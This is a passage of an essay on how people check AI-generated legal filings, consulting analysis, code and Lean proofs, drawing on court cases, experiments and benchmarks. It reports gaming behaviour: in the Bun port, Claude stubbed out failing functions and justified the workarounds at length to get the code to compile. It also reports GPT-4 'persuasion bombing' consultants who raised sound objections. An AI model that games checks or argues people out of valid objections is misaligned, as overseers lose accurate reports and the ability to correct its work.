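### Does the source exist?

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed it in March 2023. The reply cited at least six court decisions that did not exist.

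Discovering that cases had been invented took no special knowledge. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases and could not find most of them, and neither could the court. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling on the conduct of the lawyers who cited them, examines one of the invented cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", in detail. Its docket number and page reference both belonged to other cases. The text also had faults that only a lawyer would notice. One of the three judges it named sat on a different appeals court, and Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

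Schwartz had litigated for about 30 years, though not in federal court. He looked up Varghese and could not find it, but relied on it anyway. He told the court he had assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to access, and added, "I just never thought it could be made up." LoDuca read the document mainly for style and grammar and did not look up any of the cases.

Schwartz did not know how ChatGPT worked. He thought it was finding the cases somewhere, as a legal database does. A conventional database searches stored documents, so it may return irrelevant cases but does not make them up. Lawyers who supervised that kind of search had no reason to ask whether a case was real. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and made clear that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early instead of standing by the cases.

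Lawyers can hardly claim now that they didn't know AI invents material. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about five entries a day between those dates. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

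The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. It also contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of error up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. They may rank first partly because they are the easiest to prove.

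Penalties have grown since Mata's case. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing anyone before it for two years. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that her submissions cited nonexistent cases, made-up paragraphs attributed to real judgments, and real judgments that plainly contradicted her argument. The court thought a "cursory" look at its own case-law database would have exposed many of the errors.

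Long experience does not seem to protect lawyers from this. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience who resigned in March 2026 over invented quotations and misrepresented rulings in a brief. Another lawyer, with 40 years' experience, wrote a motion in a hurry one weekend, asked Microsoft's Copilot for supporting cases, and did not check that they existed. Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an American appeals court removed a federal judge from a case in October after he issued an order that cited a non-existent decision and that a law clerk had used AI to draft.

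None of this shows that supervising generated text takes domain judgement, because experts and beginners have to check citations the same way. No lawyer knows every past case, Charlotin said in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), so the only way to find out whether a citation is real is to look it up. Experts and beginners can also leave this to software, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references.

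Some checks require access to something other than a public database. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* concerns police testimony that ChatGPT invented. To expose it, someone had to compare the brief with the trial record, which takes patience but not much knowledge of criminal law.

### Does the source support the statement?

Quotations are nearly as easy to check as citations, because a program can search a judgment for the quoted words. In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in one brief that either did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them. A law clerk had already caught other invented quotations in an earlier draft. The Straits Times reports that the lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct the errors, then filed the new version without reading it. The judge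 fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

The check becomes harder if somebody removes the quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed them from fabricated quotations but left the false legal statements in place. Vaquill describes Oregon lawyers who deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly established. The court called this a coverup. A program that looks for nonexistent cases or misquoted words would have found fewer problems in the revised filings than in the originals, although the law in them was no better. Somebody has to read the legal authorities to find the problems that remain.

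Reading a judgment for this purpose takes legal training. A judgment sets out arguments that the court then rejects, and a careless reader can mistake one of them for the ruling. The ruling may apply only in one state, or a later court may have overturned it.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested how often AI tools sold to lawyers make mistakes like these. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The model can then draw on real cases instead of relying on what it learned in training. The companies had made large claims for this method, and LexisNexis, for instance, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

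The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance, so they could not choose questions to fit the results. They put the questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and to GPT-4 for comparison. They reviewed the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

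The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal products. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, for example declining to answer or not citing proper sources. At 17%, a lawyer who asks 20 questions can expect three or four answers to contain a hallucination. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, because the researchers designed the questions to expose weaknesses.

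The errors in their examples take different amounts of knowledge to catch. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, a Supreme Court case. The case is real and did use that standard, but the court overruled it in 2022. Many American lawyers would remember this, and those who didn't could rely on the warnings that legal databases attach to overruled cases. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules under which certain deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning roughly that a court has no power to overlook them. Anyone who opened the rules would see that the paragraph does not exist. But to see that the claim about deadlines is probably wrong too, a reader would have to know a 2004 Supreme Court decision about a related rule and apply its reasoning here.

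Magesh and colleagues explain why retrieval does not solve the problem. Search software usually picks documents whose wording resembles the question, but a case's legal relevance also depends on where and when a court decided it and whether an exception applies. Some questions have no settled answer for the software to find.

Retrieval should make invented cases, which anyone can catch, rarer. A larger share of the remaining errors will then be real cases that do not support the point they are cited for. Yamada's students faced a similar change when neural translation removed the easier mistakes. So the overseer of a better legal tool can have fewer errors to find but need more legal knowledge to find them.

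The test took place in 2024, and the products have changed since. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a newer comparison in October 2025. Three other legal research products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall on about 200 questions, while a group of lawyers scored 69%, which shows that human checkers make mistakes too. The comparison did not include Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool, so it cannot show whether they have improved. Specialised tools still cause trouble in court. Vaquill counts roughly 30 to 40 entries in Charlotin's database where an American lawyer's filing involved a product sold to the profession, and in many more entries the tool is unknown.

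The American Bar Association, the main professional body for lawyers in the United States, published its advisory Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion holds that lawyers need not become experts in the technology, but must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do. Schwartz lacked this knowledge of the machine. Lawyers also remain responsible for the work, and Vaquill quotes the opinion as saying that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Brainstorming may need little checking, while a court filing may need a good deal.

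In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. She does not necessarily have to read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This is reasonable for similar documents when an occasional mistake would do little harm, but it would not be safe for a brief, where a single bad citation that she did not read could get her fined.

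Courts have been stricter about filings. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* quotes a federal appeals court that fined two lawyers $15,000 each and held that a lawyer should have personally "read and verified" every citation in a filing. Reading matters because a lawyer who only confirmed that the cases existed would have missed the overruled abortion case.

### Would a specialist believe it?

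Courts are well placed to catch false citations because every brief has an opponent who is paid to attack it. A consultant's report usually goes to a client who wanted it and has no such opponent. In 2025 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to produce. Deloitte had reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Part of the job was to check whether the system's rules could be traced to the legislation, which is close to a rule audit of rule-based automation. The consultants used a generative model to help with the work.

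Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the published report and found about 20 errors. He first noticed a reference to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university. Rudge knew her work but had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press that he immediately thought an AI had invented it.

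Another error concerned Deanna Amato's case against the government over Robodebt. The report misspelt the judge's name and attributed to her a fairly long quotation that did not come from the court. Because the case ended in a settlement, the court gave no long reasoned judgment. A general reader would have seen an ordinary legal quotation, but a welfare lawyer who remembered the settlement would have had reason to doubt any quotation of the judge's reasoning.

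Deloitte issued a corrected version on 26 September 2025, disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The reference list shrank from 141 works to 127. According to the correction note, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces, there were errors in the references and in the summary of Amato's case, but the changes do not affect the report's "findings and recommendations".

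The people who approved the report before publication missed all this. It is unclear whether they lacked Rudge's knowledge or did not look, but they could have caught the invented books without his knowledge by searching a library catalogue. At five minutes each, checking 141 references takes about 12 hours, which is not much for a contract of that size.

Rudge's expertise instead helped him notice one implausible title while reading, and he then knew that the rest needed checking. A reader with no reason to doubt a reference list will probably not spend 12 hours on it. The overseer of the refund letter had no similar reason for suspicion, as nothing on the page prompted her to look up the law.

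But a specialist's sense of what is plausible has limits. If the model had credited Crawford with a book on constitutional law with a dull title, Rudge might well have missed the error. He also knows less about some of the other subjects in a report of that kind, such as software engineering. Experts are good at spotting what looks out of place in their own field, but a well-trained model tends to produce text that fits, so it would be unwise to rely on an expert's reading instead of looking things up.

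After seeing the corrected version, Rudge told the Guardian that in places Deloitte had replaced a single invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original statement had not been based on any particular source. If he is right, the new footnotes would pass every check described so far, because the references exist and may well support the statement, but somebody found them after it was written. Evidence gathered that way tends to leave out whatever points in the other direction. Rudge doubted that anyone could trust the recommendations. Deloitte and the department stood by them, and checking footnotes cannot settle the disagreement.

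### Is the analysis right?

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group that tested whether professionals notice when a model's analysis leads to the wrong conclusion. The title refers to the finding that GPT-4 did some tasks easily but failed at others that seemed no harder, so users could not readily tell which tasks it could do.

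The researchers recruited 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level, and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after brief training in how to use it. About half the consultants worked on inventing and marketing a new shoe, a task that suited the model well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks on average, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

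The other half got a task the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. These consultants had to advise the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how one should read it.

Suppose the spreadsheet shows sales of women's clothing rising from £50 million to £60 million, and sales of children's clothing rising from £20 million to £22 million. In one of the interviews, a manager mentions that £12 million of the latest women's sales came from a single contract for uniforms, which has ended. Without that contract, sales of women's clothing fell to £48 million. If a memo recommended investing in women's clothing because sales grew by 20%, every figure in it would match its source. A reader would discover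 the problem with the recommendation only by reading the interviews and seeing why the contract matters.

About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the correct recommendation, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 but no training and about 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the training. The consultants were assigned at random, so the groups should have been about equally able. Many of those who got it wrong with GPT-4 would probably have got it right without it.

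This suggests that domain judgement is not enough to catch a model's errors. The task was ordinary consulting work that most consultants could do. The training did not help, and may have made the consultants more confident in the model. The physicians in the trial of faulty diagnostic advice were also misled, despite having completed a course on AI. In Dell'Acqua's earlier study, recruiters with a better AI took less care over résumés, and carelessness may be part of the explanation here too.

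Graders also scored how well the consultants argued for their written recommendations. Consultants who had used GPT-4 received higher marks on average, even when their answer was wrong. A senior colleague at a consulting firm often reviews a memo without redoing the analysis, so she would have had less reason to question a wrong answer written with GPT-4 than one written without it.

The experiment shows how skilled people behaved when the model was wrong and they did not know it. It does not show how often AI misleads consultants in their normal work, because it used a single task, chosen so that the model would fail. It also used the GPT-4 of 2023, and a current model might well solve the task. The consultants at least took part in the work themselves. Joe Patrice, a former lawyer who edits the website Above the Law, expects more mistakes from systems that carry out a legal job from start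 to finish. He argues in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that even careful people will miss things if they took no part in the steps in between.

*GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), a follow-up by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, examines the conversations of consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or saying they disagreed. GPT-4's replies sometimes included an apology and a corrected detail, but they often went on to support the same recommendation with more data, more elaborate reasoning and a reassuring tone. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A consultant who raised a sound objection could therefore end up with a longer and more convincing case for the wrong brand.

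This study is a close reading of conversations without a controlled comparison, so it cannot show how many consultants would have reached the right answer if the model had given way. A model that drops its answer whenever a user objects will also drop correct ones. Newer models may also respond differently. But the study does explain how a conscientious overseer can fail. These consultants followed the usual advice to question the output, but they put their questions to the system that had produced it.

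Schwartz did the same when he asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and it said yes. So did the Louisiana lawyer who told Claude to fix its own quotations. Both could have got an independent answer from a database within minutes. The consultants had no database that listed the right brand. To check independently, they had to go back to the spreadsheet and the interviews and work out a recommendation themselves, which is the job they had used GPT-4 to help with.

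## Software code, where tests do part of the checking

Unlike the consultants who questioned GPT-4's advice, a programmer can run what the model wrote and see what it does. Most software teams also keep automated tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected answer. Programming is therefore a good place to look for generated work that people can supervise without reading all of it.

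### Why programmers don't read the compiler's output

Programmers have long relied on compilers to write code for them. A compiler translates source code, in a language such as C or Rust, into the instructions that a processor carries out. Most programmers never look at these instructions, and many couldn't understand them.

Programmers can ignore the machine instructions a compiler produces because the compiler has a specification, the programming language's definition of what each construct must do. A line of source code, like a sentence, has many acceptable translations, but the specification determines which ones are acceptable. Compilers do have bugs, which the engineers who build them look for by giving the same random programs to several compilers and comparing the results. One correction then serves every user, so although somebody needs to understand the compiler's output, ordinary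 programmers don't.

English lacks the precise definition that a programming language has, though people sometimes call it the new programming language and the model its compiler. A request to "refund customers who return goods on time" doesn't specify whether delivery charges count or which time zone determines when the day ends. The model has to settle these points, and two programs that settle them differently can both fit the request. To check the model's choices, someone has to know what the business wanted and examine the program or its behaviour.

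Generated code is still easier to supervise than the shop's generated letters. Once the model has written a refund program, that program is rule-based automation, so one audit of its rules covers every refund it calculates.

### Five passed tests and a wrong refund

Suppose the shop's programmer gives a model the refund policy and asks for a function that applies it. The model writes this in Python:

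```python
def refund(item, days_since_delivery):
    if days_since_delivery <= 30:
        return item.price
    if days_since_delivery <= 60:
        return item.price * 0.8
    return 0
```

The function passes all five of her tests for an £80 coat, which check that the refund is £80 on days 10 and 30, £64 on days 31 and 41, and nothing on day 61.

Then a customer buys the coat with a £20 discount code, pays £60, and returns it on day 41. The function refunds £64, which is more than she paid, because `item.price` holds the list price. The shop has always based refunds on the amount paid, so she should get £48. The policy doesn't mention this because shop assistants already knew it. All five tests used purchases at list price, so they could not expose the mistake.

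An excellent Python programmer who knew nothing about the shop would probably approve this function, since it does what the policy says. A manager who can't program might have asked about discounts at once. To find the mistake by reading the code, someone has to know both that the shop gives discounts and what the price field contains. Asking the model for more tests may not help, because if it works from the same policy, it may well write a test that expects £64.

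Once somebody notices a mistake, adding one test will guard against it, even if another model later rewrites the function. A good test suite therefore preserves the judgement of people who worked on the program earlier. A later overseer needs less domain judgement for whatever the tests cover, but just as much for the rest.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates how much tests miss. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark grades a model's solutions automatically by running tests. METR hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed code changes. Most of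 these had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them.

Maintainers can be strict with people too, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68%. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

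Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. A competent outside programmer might discover that a fix doesn't work, but would need to know the project to see that it doesn't fit with the rest of the code. The maintainers approved only 68% of the changes their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that their decisions are partly a matter of taste.

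The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

The gap may be wider for larger changes. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of a small set of problems, but none of the solutions METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. The human solutions to those problems averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. The benchmark fails any change with a fatal problem and grades the quality of the rest. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition picked those tasks for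 their difficulty, so the score is weak evidence about routine work.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Tests can do much more of the checking when they are unusually thorough. Jarred Sumner originally wrote Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, in a language called Zig. Zig programmers must release memory that the program no longer needs. Forgetting to do so leaks memory, and releasing the same memory twice may crash the program. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner thought rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year.

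*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 translated them under his supervision, and he merged the result after 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a conflict of interest. Willison provided outside support for one part of the account when he examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found signs that it was already running on the new Bun.

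The port had a far better specification than most requests to a model, because Claude had to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program. The test suite was written in TypeScript, not Zig, so it could check either version. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version only when it passed the whole suite on every platform, and he reports that he skipped or deleted no tests. Rust's compiler also checked the code mechanically. At one stage it produced about 16,000 error messages, which Claude worked through as a list of tasks.

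Some mistakes still got through. Bun's account of the port lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. One came from two commands that look alike. Zig's `assert` checks that a condition holds, and always carries out whatever the condition contains. Rust's `debug_assert!` does the same in the version programmers use for debugging, but the compiler removes it from the version that goes to users. In one place the condition also added a file to a list the program needed, so the debugging version worked but the released version broke for some users. Someone comparing the two lines could miss this unless she knew how the commands differ.

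In another place, Claude left a placeholder of 64 where the original value was 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did.

A test can fail even when the code is good. One test required Bun to report an error when a file was nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version of Bun used less of the relevant memory and could read the file, so it failed the test. A program can detect the failure, but somebody has to decide whether to change the code or the test.

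Sumner used his own knowledge mostly to organise the work. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, had it plan when the program should release each piece of memory, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. When he told Claude to get the code to compile, it began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner noticed, and told the copies of Claude that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running. He also read a lot of the Rust beside the original Zig, but hardly all of it, since the change added more than a million lines.

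The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions eventually. But a manager who could only see whether the tests passed would have had no reason to suspect that the tests might not be running, and could not have planned the translation. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, so we can't tell from the port how someone without his knowledge would have managed with the same tests. The port does show that an expert can supervise far more generated code than he could read, as long as he has a thorough specification and can correct the process that produces the code.

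### A company where people read less of the code

Few programmers have a test suite like Bun's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at an unnamed, mid-sized software company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit its use. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

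Developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI, and after allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimated the gain at about 1.46 times. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Reviewers coped partly by commenting less often, and the company turned to automatic review:

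| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the code carefully or not at all.

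The usual measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were not disproportionately busy with bug fixes after merging AI-authored code.

Reviewers decide what gets merged, so a steady merge rate may only mean that they became more lenient. Developers also undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. The results therefore do not necessarily mean that the human comments had little effect. The shop's refund function could be merged without trouble and would count as a success on both measures until someone noticed that customers were getting too much money back. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they accept that their measures miss many defects and the cost of maintaining the code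 later.

The gain also differed between newer and older code. Adopting AI tools raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, while the estimated increase in older ones was 12% and not statistically significant. Older code may involve more unwritten rules, like those of the shop in the refund example, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

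Reviewers elsewhere seem to have objected more often. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 companies. After companies introduced coding agents, pull requests took 49% longer to merge, and the share in which reviewers required changes nearly doubled. In March 2026 AI agents wrote 23.3% of review comments, so people still wrote most of them.

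### What AI reviewers catch

Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Three quarters of the maintainers used AI tools to help vet incoming code, usually to summarise a change or look for faulty logic. About a quarter had no check in place for AI-assisted code.

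An AI reviewer reads a code change and lists suspected problems. Unlike a test, it can flag a problem that nobody thought of beforehand. But its list is also generated text, and may include false alarms or miss real problems.

Sumner had at least two other copies of Claude review the code that each copy wrote. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and he told them to assume it was wrong. One reviewer examined code that asked a library to close a connection. The library finishes closing a moment later, but the new code would have released the memory immediately, while the library was still using it. The error was plausible, and the code compiled. Catching it required knowledge of how the library works, which the reviewer had even though the author had made the mistake.

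DoorDash, the food delivery company, tested its AI reviewer on 105 cases and measured weighted recall, the share of known problems the reviewer found, with serious problems counting for more. A critical problem counts 4, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. A reviewer that finds one critical problem and misses two high-severity ones therefore scores 4 out of 8, or 50%.

DoorDash's working system, which combines two Claude models, scored 53.6% and found 504 real problems. A single GPT-5.5 reviewer scored 30.7% and found 164. The better system still missed almost half of the known problems by weight. These are DoorDash's results for its own tool, and recall only counts problems that somebody has identified, so failing to catch a violation of an unwritten business rule that no tester thought of would not lower the score.

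AI reviewers are likely to miss that kind of problem. If the author and the reviewer work from the same refund policy, and it doesn't say that refunds depend on the amount paid, neither can learn this from it. Giving the reviewer a fresh start, as Sumner did, keeps the author's reasoning from influencing it but does not supply facts that both lack. Two copies of one model also learned from the same text, so they probably share misconceptions about programming. Two Claude reviewers read every line of Bun's first translation, and the 19 regressions suggest that they overlooked some of the same things.

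AI reviewers of scientific papers make the same criticisms as each other more often than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. If code review is similar, adding a second AI reviewer to the first will help less than adding a person. The AI reviewers in the study were still useful, because 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

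AI reviewers from different companies may share fewer blind spots. In DoorDash's test, pairing Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with Claude Fable 5 gave the best weighted recall. That could also be because Fable 5 is a stronger model than those in the working system.

AI has improved quickly at finding faults that people can confirm. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, said in 2025 that worthless AI-written reports of security holes were overwhelming the project. By April 2026, according to Help Net Security, the worthless reports had stopped and he was receiving a growing number of good ones, nearly all written with AI's help. A maintainer can often check such a report by trying to reproduce the fault, but no one can confirm a fault in the refund function this way until someone has specified the correct refund.

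### Learning to read code that one didn't write

People who judge generated code mostly learned to do so by writing and repairing code themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether programmers learn as much when an AI helps them. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The engineers had to complete two short coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

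Engineers who used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails, which is close to what an overseer of generated code has to do. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them themselves, which may be how they learned.

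How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose their own approach, so the first group may have been keener to learn. The experiment covered only one library and a quiz taken immediately afterwards. It examined people's failure to acquire new skills, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

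*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports on a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers and interviews with 53. They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work and needed to supervise the rest. Some feared that if they left the coding to Claude, they would lose the coding skills they needed to supervise it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One engineer said he sometimes did tasks himself that he knew Claude could do, to stay sharp.

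These are impressions from employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the company did not measure whether anyone's skills had declined. The report also discusses a more relaxed view, that programmers have moved away from the details before, for example when they stopped writing processor instructions by hand. But those programmers could safely forget the instructions because the compiler had a specification and other people were checking it. A programmer who forgets how to read source code can still run the tests, but she will find it much harder to notice what they leave out.

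## Mathematical proofs and research papers

A software test tries one input at a time, so it can miss a mistake that only another input would reveal. A mathematical proof covers every case, and whether each step follows from the earlier ones is a matter of logic. Mathematics should therefore be the field where a mechanical check is most likely to work in place of domain judgement.

### What a proof checker checks

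Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and symbols, and skip steps that they expect readers to fill in. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, allows no gaps. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the whole proof as code. Lean checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. A user can cheat by adding an assumption or by typing `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, but a program can search for both. Someone who knows no mathematics can therefore run the check and rely on the result.

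Lean can confirm that the theorem, as written in the code, follows from the definitions there, but it can't confirm that the code matches what the mathematician meant.

Suppose a mathematician who counts from 1 wants to know whether the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers is even. It is not, because 1 is too small to be such a sum, and 1 is odd. A model translates the claim into Lean:

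```lean
theorem smallest_is_even :
    Even (sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n})
```

This follows the English almost word for word, and `sInf` picks out the smallest number in a set. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so every number n is the sum of n and 0, and the set is empty. `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set of natural numbers. Since 0 is even, Lean will accept a proof of this theorem, although the mathematician's claim is false.

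*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses the same default value to get Lean to accept a statement about a nonexistent number. To catch such a mistake, a reader has to know both what the author meant and how Lean treats an empty set.

The more statements there are, the more of this reading somebody has to do. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta's paper counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users Bastounis and colleagues quote, could not find one without a fatal error. Lean had accepted the code, and Meta had left other AI systems to do most of the work of checking what it meant.

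Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can always tell whether a statement has a faithful translation. A definition may refer to a number that does not exist, and no general method can detect this in every case. This limit applies to methods that must work for every possible statement, and it does not make any particular theorem hard to check. A mathematician still has to study the definitions and the theorem, but Lean can check the proof, which is usually much longer than the theorem, so she has far less to read.

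### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

An overseer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can leave the checking to Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. However, the proof that Lean accepts may not be the one that people read.

The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. As an example, Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof of this, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who heard only that Lean accepted the proof might conclude that the written argument was sound.

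A much more famous proof has the same gap. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there is a $1 million prize for proving whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours writing a version in Lean.

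Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two versions and described two mismatches. The first is in an intermediate result that limits how sharply a certain function can vary. The written version requires control over four more derivatives (successive rates of change) of the input than of the output. The Lean version requires five, so it proves a weaker result. The second mismatch is that the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative result can't cite the Lean code as confirmation.

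NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". There is also a dispute about the theorem itself. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Lean cannot check whether a theorem answers the question that people cared about.

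### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

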